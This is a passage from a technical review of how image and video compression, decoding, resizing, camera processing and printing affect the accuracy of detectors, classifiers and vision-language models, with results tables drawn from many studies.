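*On the Impact of Lossy Image and Video Compression* (Poyser, Atapour-Abarghouei and Breckon, 2020), an early broad study, tested networks for five tasks. Compared with JPEG quality 95, the object detector lost less than 4 points of mAP at quality 50, 16 points at quality 15 and 52 points at quality 5. A network that locates people's joints lost 6, 30 and 61 points at the same qualities. A network that labels every pixel of a street scene lost less accuracy, with the share of correct pixels falling from 91% at quality 95 to 78% at quality 5. The paper places the threshold for a sharp decline at quality 15, but it tested nothing between 50 and 15, and two of the networks had already lost a lot by 15.

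Gandor and Nalepa ran nine detectors on 5,000 COCO pictures at every quality setting from 1 to 100. Mean average precision fell slowly and steadily as quality dropped from 96 to about 40, and then faster. Compression mainly made the detectors miss objects. The share of objects they found dropped rapidly below quality 30, while the share of their detections that were correct hardly changed.

Scores for objects smaller than 32 by 32 pixels started lower and fell faster. Such an object covers only a few blocks, so the loss of one or two coefficients can remove much of what distinguishes it. Results varied widely between pictures. All nine detectors found some objects even at quality 1, but one detector needed quality 30 to label two bears correctly. At quality 20, its labels for them included teddy bear, dog, elephant and sheep.

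Newer detectors show a similar pattern. *Evaluating the Performance of Open-Vocabulary Object Detection in Low-quality Image* (Wu, 2025) tested six open-vocabulary detectors, which work from a text prompt. The table gives mAP on COCO, in percent, for four of them.

| Detector | Original | Quality 80 | Quality 40 | Quality 20 | Quality 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWLv2-L/14 | 34.3 | 36.3 | 36.2 | 34.8 | 8.6 |
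| Grounding DINO (Tiny) | 31.3 | 30.4 | 27.6 | 23.5 | 1.6 |
| OWL-ViT B/16 | 24.9 | 20.1 | 16.9 | 15.5 | 0.6 |
| Detic | 22.8 | 22.0 | 20.3 | 16.7 | 0.2 |

OWLv2-L/14 was almost unaffected down to quality 20, where Grounding DINO had lost a quarter of its score. All the models' scores collapsed at the lowest setting, but the table does not show where between 20 and 0 this happened. OWLv2-L/14 scored higher on compressed pictures than on the originals, and OWL-ViT B/16 lost almost 5 points at the mild setting of 80. These odd results suggest that something besides compression differed between the compressed and original sets.

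Classifiers often lose less accuracy, especially when one object fills the picture. In *Do Waste Classifiers Recognise Items They Have Never Seen?* (2026), strong JPEG compression lowered one classifier's score from 98.0% to 96.7% and another's from 97.4% to 96.1%. The score is averaged over classes and reflects both missed and false identifications.

Compression can also correct a classifier's mistakes. Yang, Amer and Jiang (2021), in *Compression Helps Deep Learning in Image Classification*, made ten JPEG versions of each ImageNet picture and showed that choosing the best version for each one improved accuracy significantly. But they assumed the correct label was known when the version was chosen, and in practice it isn't. Trying eleven versions of each picture, counting the original, also gives the classifier more chances to be right.

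Poyser and colleagues tested a network that recognises human actions on H.264 video, raising the constant rate factor to compress it more strongly. Accuracy fell from 84% at a factor of 23 to 74% at 25, then to 71% at 40 and 41% at 50. They placed the threshold at 40, despite the earlier drop. Between 23 and 25, the accuracy of the part of the network that analyses motion fell from 70% to 45%, while that of the part that analyses single frames barely changed. A system that depends on small changes between frames can therefore fail well before single frames look bad.

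Drones that search for missing people often have to send video over a weak radio link. In *UAV-Based Human Body Detector Selection and Fusion for Geolocated Saliency Map Generation*, Rudol, Doherty and colleagues (2024) compressed 69 minutes of drone footage with the video codecs H.264, H.265 and VP9, at bitrates from 20 megabits per second (Mbps) down to 0.05. Most of the person detectors they tested did about as well at 2.5 Mbps, or even 1 Mbps, as at 20. Below that, scores fell quickly with H.264 and more slowly with VP9. H.265 did best and remained usable down to 0.5 Mbps.

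The video had 1,024 by 576 pixels and 30 frames per second, so 1 Mbps is about 0.06 bits per pixel. The encoders ran at their fastest setting, which compresses less efficiently, so slower encoding could lower the limit. The detector designs dated from 2018 or earlier, and newer ones may have a different limit. Two small detectors scored poorly at every bitrate but hardly got worse as the bitrate fell. They shrink each frame to 300 by 300 pixels, which probably removes much of the detail that compression would have removed.

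Vision-language models start to have serious trouble at a similar number of bits per pixel, although still images and video are not directly comparable. *Benchmarking and Enhancing VLM for Compressed Image Understanding* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested nine such models on more than a million images compressed with 11 codecs. The threshold was about 0.1 bits per pixel, or 12.5 kilobytes for a one-megapixel image. Larger models did not consistently lose less performance than smaller ones from the same family.

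The loss varied greatly with the kind of task. The table gives the average loss for the model Qwen2.5-VL-7B, in points out of 100, on a test of reading text and a test of general questions about pictures.

| Codec | Type | Reading text | General questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | traditional | 33.5 | 18.0 |
| H.266 | traditional | 24.2 | 8.0 |
| ELIC | learned | 8.7 | 4.0 |
| RDEIC | generative | 40.0 | 2.2 |
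| StableCodec | generative | 66.2 | 4.5 |

The codecs cover different bitrate ranges, so the rows do not rank them. The last two rows still clearly show that generative codecs preserve what a scene contains but can replace the letters on a sign with different or meaningless ones.

### Driving a car over a 5G connection

In teleoperated driving, an operator in a control room takes over a self-driving car that cannot handle a situation. The car sends camera images, and often laser scanner (lidar) measurements, over the mobile network. A detector can mark pedestrians and vehicles in the received images to alert the operator.

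Fezeu, Carpenter and colleagues (2025), in *Teleoperating Autonomous Vehicles over Commercial 5G Networks*, compared the upload speed a remotely driven car needs with the speeds available in Minneapolis. Four cameras and one lidar scanner needed about 309 Mbps, but the average upload speeds of three US operators, measured from a moving car, were 47, 72 and 78 Mbps. Download speeds were several times higher because operators design their networks mainly for downloads.

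Delay matters as well as capacity, because the operator should see each frame within about 100 milliseconds. Fezeu and colleagues first streamed the front camera as Motion JPEG, which compresses every frame separately, and 29% of the frames arrived late. Only 0.5% arrived late when they used H.265.

H.265 compression reduced the bitrate of the camera video almost 18-fold, from 87.97 to 4.946 Mbps, but the detector YOLOv8 then reported fewer objects. Some of the lost detections could have been false alarms, so the count alone doesn't show whether accuracy fell. Accuracy did fall on nuScenes, a driving data set with labelled objects, and bicycles became nearly undetectable at low H.265 quality.

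H.265 reduced accuracy more than H.264 in this driving study but did best in the drone study by Rudol and colleagues, which compared the codecs at equal bitrates. The results are compatible if the driving study ran H.265 at a lower bitrate than H.264.

In a follow-up from the same university, *Impact of Data Compression on Downstream AI Tasks*, Zhang, Sleder and colleagues (2026) found even less upload capacity, with speeds below 10 Mbps in almost 70% of measurements and below 40 Mbps in 90%. They then compressed nuScenes images with Motion JPEG at several strengths and ran BEVFusion, a network that locates objects in three dimensions from cameras, lidar or both. With cameras alone, accuracy fell for every class as compression increased, and it fell most for pedestrians and motorcycles.

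This fits the results for small objects, since a distant pedestrian or motorcycle is only a few pixels wide. But the test used just 81 validation samples, each with six camera pictures, so the results for individual classes may rest on few objects. The study's quality scale runs from 5 to 30, and higher numbers mean worse images, the reverse of the usual JPEG scale. At 5, the pictures still looked much like the originals and took up a fifth of the space. A value of 30 is the strongest compression tested and is not equivalent to the JPEG quality of 30 below which Gandor and Nalepa's detectors began to miss many more objects.

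Zhang, Sleder and colleagues also looked for the best trade-off by dividing mAP by file size. The ratio was highest with the strongest image compression and coarse lidar data. This ratio can be high for small files even when accuracy is poor, so it is a weak guide to safety. A better starting point would be to set a limit on missed pedestrians and choose the smallest file that stays within it.

Lidar can make up for some of the loss. Fezeu and colleagues found that detection was much more accurate with cameras and lidar together than with cameras alone. Sending H.265 video along with lidar data thinned to about one point per half-metre cube required 66 Mbps, a quarter less than the Motion JPEG video alone. That still exceeds the average upload speed of one of the three operators.

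### Codecs for people and codecs for machines

JPEG and the H.26x codecs save bits by discarding detail that people are least likely to notice. According to *Multi-task Just Recognizable Difference for Video Coding for Machines* (2026), the codecs' designers relied on two features of human vision: lower sensitivity to some spatial frequencies, and masking, in which a busy texture hides errors. Neural networks have different sensitivities. The filtering experiments by Yin and colleagues showed that classifiers can use high-frequency patterns that people barely see, and coarse quantisation removes many of those patterns.

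The effect of compression also depends on the size of the object. A pedestrian 10 pixels wide and 25 high covers about 0.01% of a full-HD frame. Blurring the pedestrian into the background hardly changes the frame's PSNR or a viewer's overall impression, but it can make a detector miss the person.

The mismatch does little harm when compression is mild. In *DinoLink* (2026), Zhu, Que and colleagues found an mAP of 38.8% on driving images at both JPEG quality 100 and quality 90, although the quality 90 images took less than half the bits.

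Ordinary image-quality metrics predict a detector's performance poorly. *Machine vision-aware quality metrics for compressed image and video assessment* (Dremin, Kozhemyakov and colleagues, 2024) compared almost 40 metrics, including PSNR and SSIM, with how well detectors found objects, faces and number plates in compressed pictures. The rank correlations were only about 0.2 to 0.3, where 1 would mean that the metric and the detector ranked all pictures in the same order. This may be partly because some objects are hard to detect in any version of a picture, and a measure of distortion does not account for that.

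Dremin and colleagues therefore trained small networks to predict detection quality from the original and compressed pictures. Predictions for whole pictures were hardly better, with correlations of 0.29 to 0.37, because an average over several objects hides the loss of one. They then made a separate prediction for each object, which requires knowing where the objects are, and their final metrics did better than the existing ones.

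The Moving Picture Experts Group (MPEG), which helped develop H.264 and H.265, began work on video coding for machines in July 2019. One branch of this work keeps ordinary codecs and adds tools around them. *Symmetric Entropy-Constrained Video Coding for Machines* (2025) lists tools that change the resolution and frame rate, treat important regions specially, and reduce the number of brightness levels.

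Compression can favor some regions of an image without changes to the codec. *Saliency Driven Imagery Preprocessing for Efficient Compression* (2026) describes a method that smooths everything except likely objects before compression, so that the background needs fewer bits. Detection was better than on uniformly smoothed images of the same bitrate. However, if the method overlooks an object in the first step, it may smooth that object away.

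An ordinary encoder chooses its settings by weighing file size against pixel errors. *Video Coding for Machines with Feature-Based Rate-Distortion Optimization* (2022) uses changes in a neural network's internal features instead of pixel errors, and any standard decoder can read the result. The method saved up to 5.5% of the bitrate at equal accuracy, or up to 10% when it could also vary the quantisation between blocks. Encoding took about 2.3 times as long.

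Larger savings are possible with feature coding, in which the camera runs the first layers of the network and sends their output instead of a picture, and a server runs the rest. *Inter-Feature-Map Differential Coding of Surveillance Video* (Iino, Takahashi and colleagues, 2024) splits a detector in this way and sends only the differences between the features of consecutive frames. On 27 synthetic videos of pedestrians, the method matched or beat H.265 as long as the loss of average precision stayed under 2%. It helped most when people were very small or blended into the background.

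Zhu and colleagues compressed driving pictures much further, to 0.021 bits per pixel, by selecting the most informative patches and sending a short code for each. The detector reached an mAP of 32.8%, 6 points below its score on lightly compressed pictures. It scored 38.1% with the strongest ordinary compression in their main comparison, but that used 21 times as many bits, so the comparison doesn't show how an ordinary codec would perform at such a low bitrate.

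Feature coding often saves more bits than coding pictures for machines, but, as *Machines Serve Human* (2025) points out, people cannot recover the full image from the features. Teleoperated driving therefore cannot rely on feature coding alone, because the operator has to see the road.

### Training on compressed images

Retraining recovers much of the lost accuracy on still images. Poyser and colleagues retrained their networks on images compressed to a given quality and tested them at the same quality. The table gives mAP in percent for the object detector and for the network that locates people's joints.

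| JPEG quality | Detector, original | Detector, retrained | Joints, original | Joints, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 70.3 | – | 71.1 | – |
| 75 | 68.6 | 69.4 | 68.9 | 70.8 |
| 50 | 66.6 | 69.2 | 65.5 | 67.8 |
| 15 | 54.5 | 64.7 | 41.3 | 65.4 |
| 10 | 44.2 | 62.7 | 32.3 | 59.7 |
| 5 | 18.7 | 55.9 | 9.8 | 45.4 |

At quality 5, retraining recovered 72% of the detector's lost accuracy and 58% of the accuracy lost in locating joints. The conditions were favourable because the training and test pictures had the same quality. Pictures from the web or from a connection of varying speed differ in quality, and the experiments with blur showed how much a mismatch between training and test pictures can reduce accuracy.

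Retraining on compressed video made action recognition worse at moderate compression. At an H.264 factor of 40, overall accuracy fell from 71% to 67% because the part of the network that analyses motion learned almost nothing from the compressed video, and its accuracy dropped from 39% to 9%. At a factor of 50, overall accuracy rose from 41% to 56%, with the improvement coming from the part that analyses single frames. Poyser and colleagues suggest retraining only that part, but they did not test this.

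Zhang, Xu and colleagues distinguish two causes of error when vision-language models process compressed images. Compression discards some information, which training cannot restore. It also makes images look unlike those the model was trained on, so the model fails to use some of the information that remains. To address the second problem, the researchers trained a small additional network, an adaptor, which improved performance by 10% to 30% across different codecs and bitrates.

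## Decoding, resizing, colour conversion and in-camera processing

The pixels that a network receives from a compressed image file depend partly on the software that decodes the file, converts its colours and resizes the picture. Different programs give slightly different results at each step. People rarely notice these differences, but a network can lose accuracy if its developers train it with one program and then run it on a device that uses another.

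### Decoding and colour conversion

The inverse cosine transform, which turns a JPEG file's coefficients back into pixel values, takes most of a decoder's computing time, so some programs use a faster approximation. Wang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise*, give this as a main reason why decoders produce different pixel values from the same file. If one decoder calculates a value of 127.4 and another 127.6, the network receives 127 from the first and 128 from the second after rounding.

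Networks usually take red, green and blue values as input, but many hardware decoders output a format called NV12, which stores a brightness value for every pixel but only one pair of colour values for each two-by-two square of pixels. If a distant brake light fills one pixel of a square with pure red (255, 0, 0) and the other three are white, converting to NV12 and back turns the red pixel a dull brownish red, about (121, 57, 57), and the white pixels slightly pink. Many JPEG photographs have already lost this colour detail in compression.

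### Shrinking a picture

Resizing usually changes the pixels more. Take a row of black and white stripes, each one pixel wide:

0, 255, 0, 255, 0, 255, 0, 255

The simplest way to halve a row of eight pixels that alternate between black (0) and white (255) is nearest-neighbour resizing, which keeps every second pixel. The result is four black pixels or four white ones, depending on where it starts. Averaging each pair instead gives four grey pixels of about 128. The stripes are too fine to show in either result, but averaging preserves the row's overall brightness. When Wang, Li and colleagues halved a test picture of 6 by 6 pixels with the nearest-neighbour functions of two popular programs, Pillow returned solid black and OpenCV solid white.

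Other shrinking factors can create patterns that were never in the scene. If the program keeps one pixel every 2.1 positions, rounding each position down, it picks ten black pixels in a row, then ten white ones, and so on, which turns the fine stripes into broad ones. This effect is called aliasing. Typical causes are brick walls, fences and striped shirts. An anti-alias filter prevents most of it by averaging over an area that grows as the picture shrinks.

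Two common methods, bilinear and bicubic interpolation, calculate each new pixel as a weighted average of the nearest 4 or 16 old ones, respectively. Pillow averages over more pixels when it shrinks a picture, but OpenCV's standard versions do not. If a picture shrinks to a quarter of its width and height, each new pixel replaces 16 old ones, but OpenCV's bilinear method uses only 4 of them. Functions with the same name in the two libraries can therefore produce different pictures.

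To measure how decoding and resizing affect accuracy, Wang, Li and colleagues built ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet prepared with three decoders and six resizing methods. They trained a ResNet-50 with each resizing method and tested each network with all six. The table gives top-1 accuracy, in percent, for some combinations of training and test methods.

| Trained with | Pillow bilinear | Pillow bicubic | OpenCV bilinear | OpenCV bicubic | OpenCV nearest |
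|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pillow bilinear | 76.6 | 76.5 | 75.3 | 74.1 | 72.1 |
| OpenCV bilinear | 75.8 | 76.4 | 76.7 | 76.4 | 75.2 |
| OpenCV nearest | 74.8 | 75.5 | 76.1 | 76.2 | 76.1 |
| Random mixture | 76.2 | 76.3 | 76.4 | 76.3 | 75.8 |

The network trained with Pillow's bilinear method did equally well with Pillow's bicubic method, which also filters out aliasing. It lost 1.2 and 2.5 points with the two OpenCV methods that filter less, and 4.5 points with nearest-neighbour resizing, which does not filter at all. This suggests that the losses came from aliasing that was absent from its training images. Two ready-made ResNet-50 networks varied by 1.3 and 5.0 points across the six methods. *RobustMQ* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) also found nearest-neighbour resizing the most harmful of these changes of method for networks whose internal numbers had been rounded to a few bits to fit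 small devices.

An easy remedy is to choose the resizing method at random at each training step. The network in the last row was trained this way, and its accuracy stayed within 0.7 points across all the methods.

Decoders mattered less, although the results were inconsistent. Switching between the Pillow, OpenCV and FFmpeg decoders changed the accuracy of one ready-made ResNet-50 by less than 0.03 points, but a network trained with Pillow's decoder lost 1.1 points when run with FFmpeg's.

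Retraining cannot recover detail that resizing has removed. *Certified Interface Aliases* (2026) shows how to construct pairs of different images that a standard resizer turns into identical inputs. The striped row and a plain black one can form such a pair under nearest-neighbour resizing. No network can tell the two apart afterwards, and asking a vision-language model to look again does not help. Work by Zhang, summarised in *Reading Right, Answering Wrong* (2026), also links aliasing to networks' tendency to change their answer when a picture shifts slightly.

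### Differences in the rest of the software

*SysNoise* (2023) added colour conversion and several steps inside and after the network. One is rounding, up or down, the output size of a layer that shrinks the network's internal features. The table shows how many points each swap took off the scores of a ResNet-50 classifier (initially 76.4% top-1 accuracy) and a Faster R-CNN detector (initially 37.4% mAP).

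| What changed after training | Classifier | Detector |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Resizing method, average | 0.75 | 1.12 |
| Resizing method, worst | 1.69 | 3.15 |
| Colour conversion | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Rounding of feature size | 1.24 | 3.14 |
| Enlarging of features in the detector | – | 1.66 |
| Calculation of box edges | – | 2.39 |
| All changes together | 3.95 | 10.67 |

Changes in the picture caused only part of the detector's loss of more than 10 points, and some of the largest single losses came from the software that runs the network.

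In the decoder row, the classifier lost about a point and the detector almost nothing, which is odd. The classifiers were trained with NVIDIA's DALI, which both decodes and resizes images, and the detectors with Pillow. In the ImageNet-S tests, a ResNet-50 scored 78.1% with DALI, 77.4% with any of the other decoders followed by Pillow's bilinear resizing, and 78.0% with OpenCV's bilinear resizing. Some of the loss that *SysNoise* counts under decoding may therefore come from resizing.

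Small networks lost the most accuracy. MCUNet, a classifier of under one megabyte for tiny devices, lost 9.3 points with the worst resizing method. Colour conversion lowered the accuracy of the transformer classifiers tested by up to 1.2 points, far more than it lowered ResNet-50's. Standard data augmentation, which trains a network on altered images, reduced the losses from some of the processing changes but not from resizing.

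### Vision-language models

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, March 2026) tested a much wider range of changes on 11 open-weight vision-language models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 30 billion parameters. The benchmark has 49 transformations, 42 applied at three strengths and 7 that are either on or off, which makes 133 settings. The main averages cover nine models and leave out two versions that reason at length before answering.

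On MMBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about pictures, the nine models answered 85% to 91% of questions correctly with clean pictures and about 41% on average with no picture. Most mild changes had little effect. Depending on the model, 64% to 91% of the mild settings lowered accuracy by no more than 1 point. The table gives the average loss in points for two of the families.

| Change | Qwen3-VL, mild | Qwen3-VL, strong | InternVL3.5, mild | InternVL3.5, strong |
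|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upsampling | 2.3 | 28.7 | 3.8 | 30.6 |
| Elastic distortion | 0.8 | 25.3 | 0.8 | 26.3 |
| Pixelation | 0.2 | 6.1 | 0.6 | 13.0 |
| Shot noise | 0.6 | 5.1 | 3.3 | 12.4 |
| Glass blur | 7.0 | 4.1 | 9.8 | 7.1 |
| JPEG compression | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Saxena and colleagues conclude that how degraded an image looks to a person is a poor guide to how much a model's performance drops. In their main example, mild glass blur, which looks harmless, lowered scores by 8.1 points on average, while darkening a picture to a tenth of its brightness lowered them by 1.6. The darkening figure is uncertain because the appendix gives 4.0 points for the Qwen3-VL family alone, but both figures are well below 8.

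Glass blur was also unusual in that it did less harm at stronger settings. It imitates frosted glass by swapping neighbouring pixels as well as blurring, but the appendix lists only the blur width for each level. If the amount of swapping was similar at every level, the stronger blur may have smoothed over the swapped pixels.

The result for upsampling, which lowered accuracy by 26 to 34 points at its strongest setting, needs even more careful interpretation. The appendix describes upsampling only as enlargement by interpolation, by a factor of 1.5, 3 or 6. Enlarging a whole picture removes nothing from it, so such a large loss is surprising. If the program then cropped the enlarged picture back to its original size, a factor of 6 would leave only a thirty-sixth of the scene, and many questions would be about things no longer in view. Lost sharpness is a less likely cause, since shrinking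 pictures to 15% of their size lowered the model families' accuracy by only 5 to 10 points.

Real systems enlarge small pictures to fit a network's input, and digital zoom crops and enlarges. A sixfold enlargement is unusual, though, and an accidental crop of that size would be a fault. The mild setting, a factor of 1.5, is closer to ordinary use and lowered accuracy by 1.8 to 4.5 points. Elastic distortion, which bends a picture as if it were printed on rubber, lowered accuracy by 23 to 29 points at full strength. It is not a normal processing step, and its nearest everyday equivalents are the distortions caused by hot air and crumpled paper.

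Turning pictures upside down lowered scores by 10.3 points, and inverting their colours lowered them by 10.1. The benchmark keeps the original answers, so some of these errors may be correct descriptions of the altered picture. For example, a model is marked wrong if it calls a red car cyan after the colours are inverted.

Saxena and colleagues suggest that geometric changes do so much harm because most vision-language models cut a picture into small square patches, and these changes disturb the pattern within each patch. They did not test this explanation. On MMMU-Pro, a set of exam-style questions, the largest loss was 14.5 points, but having the picture raised the models' scores by only about 12 points. A later version of *VLM-RobustBench* covers 15 models, including GPT-5.4-mini, and has the same main findings.

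### How current services shrink images

The most common resizing step in vision-language models is shrinking, which often happens before the model receives the image. *Know When to Zoom* (Vohra and Xu, 2026) measured the effect of shrinking in November 2026 on seven models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6.1 Sol. Claude's service reduces large pictures to 2,576 pixels or fewer on the long side. A car 20 pixels wide in a drone photograph of 8,000 by 6,000 pixels is about 6 pixels wide when it reaches the model. OpenAI's default setting keeps pictures at full size but rejects very large ones, including one of that size.

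As an eye test, Vohra and Xu printed random five-character codes on grey backgrounds of different sizes. A red ring marked each code, so the difficulty was in reading it, not finding it. The table gives the height, in pixels of the original image, at which each model read capital letters correctly half the time.

| Model and setting | Background 1,024 pixels wide | 4,096 pixels | 8,000 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
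| Claude Sonnet 5.5, default | 4.2 | 6.5 | 12.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, default | 4.7 | 8.1 | 14.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high | 4.2 | 7.5 | 13.2 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, high | 4.2 | 8.5 | 15.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, default | 5.4 | 9.0 | 15.1 |

Comparing two Claude settings directly tested whether models needed larger letters on larger backgrounds because the images were shrunk. On the largest background, the newer setting keeps 1.74 times as many pixels in each direction as the older one. Under the older setting, letters had to be 1.73 times as tall for Haiku and 1.78 times as tall for Sonnet, close to the expected 1.74. Shrinking cannot explain everything, because Qwen's host passes on the 4,096-pixel picture without shrinking it, and Qwen still needed larger letters on that picture than on the smallest one.

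The researchers also asked 601 questions about small details in large photographs. Sending an overview with up to nine tiles cut from the original raised accuracy by 11 to 15 points for the Claude and Gemini models. GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy rose from 50.7% to 83.7% because its service no longer rejected the larger photographs. When a detail was lost, Claude and Gemini both answered about half the time that they could not tell. Gemini gave a confident wrong answer in 43% to 48% of these cases and Claude in 5% to 9%, so a user of Claude is more likely to notice that a detail is missing.

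Shrinking can also hide distortions. Averaging blocks of 4 by 4 pixels, for example, reduces independent noise to a quarter of its strength. *Believing Is Seeing* (2026) tested LLaVA-1.5, BakLLaVA and InstructBLIP, three older models that shrink every picture to 336 or 224 pixels. Adding blur and noise to the full-size picture hardly changed how often the models' answers matched what it showed. Adding the same amounts after shrinking reduced that rate to between 34% and 37% at the strongest blur. A blur width in pixels therefore means little unless the test also specifies the picture's size when the blur is applied.

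### Processing inside the camera

The image signal processor (ISP) makes larger changes than any decoder, and does so by design. Demosaicing can colour an edge falsely when the neighbouring elements it uses lie on both sides. Suppose a red element lies just on the white side of an edge between white and black. Three of its green neighbours have values of 200 and the fourth has a value of 40, so a simple average gives the pixel a green value of 160 instead of 200, which makes the white edge look pink.

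White balance multiplies the three colours by different factors to remove the tint of the light. If white paper under a lamp has values of 240 in red, 200 in green and 120 in blue, multiplying red by 0.83 and blue by 1.67 makes it neutral. Denoising averages similar pixels. Tone mapping brightens shadows so that a wide range of light fits on a screen. A common curve scales each value to between 0 and 1 and raises it to the power of 1/2.2. This lifts a shadow from 0.05 to 0.26 and more than doubles the noise in it. Sharpening adds back the difference between the picture and a blurred copy, which makes edges steeper but can leave bright or dark rims beside them.

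Manufacturers originally chose these steps to please human viewers. Kühr and colleagues describe how car cameras already depart from this aim. Some sensors replace part of the colour mosaic with clear elements, and many combine several exposures to cover very bright and very dark areas.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *AdaptiveISP*, tested how much an ISP chosen to suit a detector can improve detection. They left the detector, YOLOv3, unchanged and trained a small second network to pick processing steps and their settings, one step at a time. They rewarded each step by how much it reduced the detector's error. On 400 photographs taken in low light, mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 rose from 55.6% with the existing ISP to 71.4%. Two detectors not used in training also improved, YOLOX from 57.0% to 69.7% and DDQ from 50.3% to 74.0%.

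Nearly all of this gain came from tuning the ISP for detection rather than from adapting it to each picture. An earlier method, which used fixed steps and settings tuned for the detector, reached 70.1% on the same photographs. On 141 street scenes from a phone, the fixed method scored 69.8% and the adaptive one 70.1%. Wang, Xu and colleagues also compared three of the step sequences their network had chosen. Using the wrong sequence for a group of pictures lowered the score by at most 1 point.

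Short sequences were enough, with one step reaching 69.6% and two steps 70.9%. The network almost always selected colour correction, tone mapping and a step that can sharpen or blur. For very noisy images it tended to remove most of the colour first, which a photographer would seldom want. It never selected the separate denoising step, even when slow steps carried no penalty. This fits the earlier result that denoising before classification increased ResNet-50's errors on ImageNet-C. It does not show that noise is harmless, because blurring and removing colour also reduce noise.

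A detector trained on raw sensor readings, without the ISP, may need retraining for each new sensor because raw formats differ between cameras. Wang, Xu and colleagues also cite evidence that such detectors still do worse than detectors given processed pictures.

### Traces of processing in a network's features

Processing can affect a network even when accuracy on ordinary tests barely changes. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues, 2025) studied 47 encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding. Many other systems use these embeddings to label pictures or find similar ones. Ideally, an embedding would describe only what is in the picture.

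The researchers processed ImageNet pictures in different ways and trained a simple classifier to guess the processing from an encoder's embedding alone. With CLIP-type encoders, which learn from pictures and captions, the classifier identified the level of JPEG compression, sharpening or resizing more than 80% of the time. Chance would be 17% for JPEG compression, which had six levels, and 33% for sharpening and resizing. The interpolation method was harder to identify, but with the best encoders the classifier still did well above chance.

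Embeddings also contained information about the camera. Ramos and colleagues masked 95% of each picture, so that little of its content remained, and tried to identify the camera's manufacturer from nine options. Accuracy was above 20% for all the CLIP-type encoders and above 30% for some, compared with 11% by chance.

To test whether such traces affect the labels, the researchers gave each new picture the most common label among the ten stored pictures with the most similar embeddings. Accuracy rose when only the stored pictures with the right label had the same processing as the new picture, and fell when only those with wrong labels did. JPEG compression had the largest effect, followed by sharpening and resizing, while the interpolation method hardly mattered. Accuracy was only slightly lower when processing was assigned at random than when all pictures had identical processing.

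Processing is therefore a danger when it correlates with the label. If a factory photographs good parts with one camera and faulty parts with another, a system may learn to recognise the camera. It would pass a test on pictures collected in the same way but fail once the same camera photographs both kinds of part.

A test with real cameras gave a similar result. The researchers photographed 730 objects and scenes with both a modern smartphone and an older digital camera, then used one photograph from each pair to search for the other. One encoder found the match almost every time when the search photograph and the competing photographs came from different types of camera, but less than 85% of the time when they came from the same type.

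CLIP-type encoders were the most affected, and encoders that learn from pictures without labels or captions were the least. The latter usually train on heavily cropped, blurred and recoloured copies of each picture, which discourages reliance on traces of processing. Ramos and colleagues tested this explanation by training a CLIP-type model with and without these changes to the pictures. The changes reduced the processing information in its embeddings.

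## Printing a picture and photographing it again

Print-and-capture means printing a picture and photographing the print, so the final image is affected by the ink, the paper, the lamp and a second pass through a camera. Some systems have to read printed pictures, and researchers also use prints as a cheap way to photograph thousands of labelled pictures with a real camera. How much accuracy a network loses depends heavily on ordinary choices such as print size and exposure.

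### From pixels to ink

A picture file has a width in pixels but no fixed width in centimetres. If the software gives each pixel one printer dot, a picture 500 pixels wide prints at 500/600 = 0.83 inches, or 2.1 cm, on a printer set to 600 dots per inch. Stretching it to 13 cm gives the printer about six dots in each direction for every pixel, but adds no detail to the file.

The extra dots help because a basic printer can only place a dot of ink or leave the paper bare. It imitates grey by filling part of a cell, a small group of dots. A single dot can show two levels, while a cell of 6 by 6 dots can show 37, from empty to full. On the 2.1 cm print, each cell has to cover many pixels. Cells of 8 by 8 dots allow 65 levels, but only about 62 of them span the 500 pixels.

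Real prints keep more detail than this, because most printer software arranges the dots to preserve edges and many inkjet printers vary the size of the drops. Printers still trade fine detail against smooth tones. Edges become ragged, the dot pattern replaces fine texture, and gentle shading turns grainy. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports that accuracy on ballot marks fell from over 99% to under 90% when the marks were printed and scanned, and attributes the fall to the dot pattern and the small number of printable tones.

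Ink also spreads on the paper, and light scatters sideways inside the paper and is absorbed by nearby dots. Both effects darken the print, which is called dot gain. An area with 40% ink cover in the file can look like 60% on paper, and middle greys darken more than very light or very dark tones. Printer software can compensate for the average darkening by making the dots smaller, but it can't restore thin white gaps that the ink has filled.

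Vivid colours change more than dull ones, because many of them lie outside the printer's gamut. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, printed and scanned a chart of 216 evenly spaced colours and compared the results with the file. The median difference was 14.4 on a scale where people can barely see a difference of 1, and one colour in twenty was off by about 25 or more. They also calculated chroma, the distance of a colour from grey:

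$$C^*=\sqrt{(a^*)^2+(b^*)^2}$$

Here *a\** runs from green to red and *b\** from blue to yellow. Printing reduced average chroma, or colourfulness, by about 46%, from 60.1 to 32.7. Most photographs contain fewer vivid colours than such a chart and would lose less chroma. The figures apply to only one printer and one material.

### From paper back to pixels

A glossy print reflects some of the lamp's light straight into the lens. This lowers contrast because it adds roughly the same amount of light to dark and bright parts of the picture where the glare falls. Suppose white paper reflects 90% of the light and black ink 4%, so white is about 22 times as bright as black. If glare adds 10 percentage points to each, white is only about 7 times as bright. Faint edges and texture in dark areas disappear first, and colours look washed out.

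Two materials whose colours match under one light may not match under another, as Sharma and Trussell (1997) explain in *Digital Color Imaging*. The colour errors that Shrestha and colleagues measured with a scanner could therefore be different in daylight.

If the camera is not square to the page, the far side looks smaller. *StegaStamp* (2019), which describes a method for hiding links in printed photographs, notes that a formula called a homography connects any two views of a flat surface:

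$$x'=\frac{h_1x+h_2y+h_3}{h_7x+h_8y+1},\qquad y'=\frac{h_4x+h_5y+h_6}{h_7x+h_8y+1}$$

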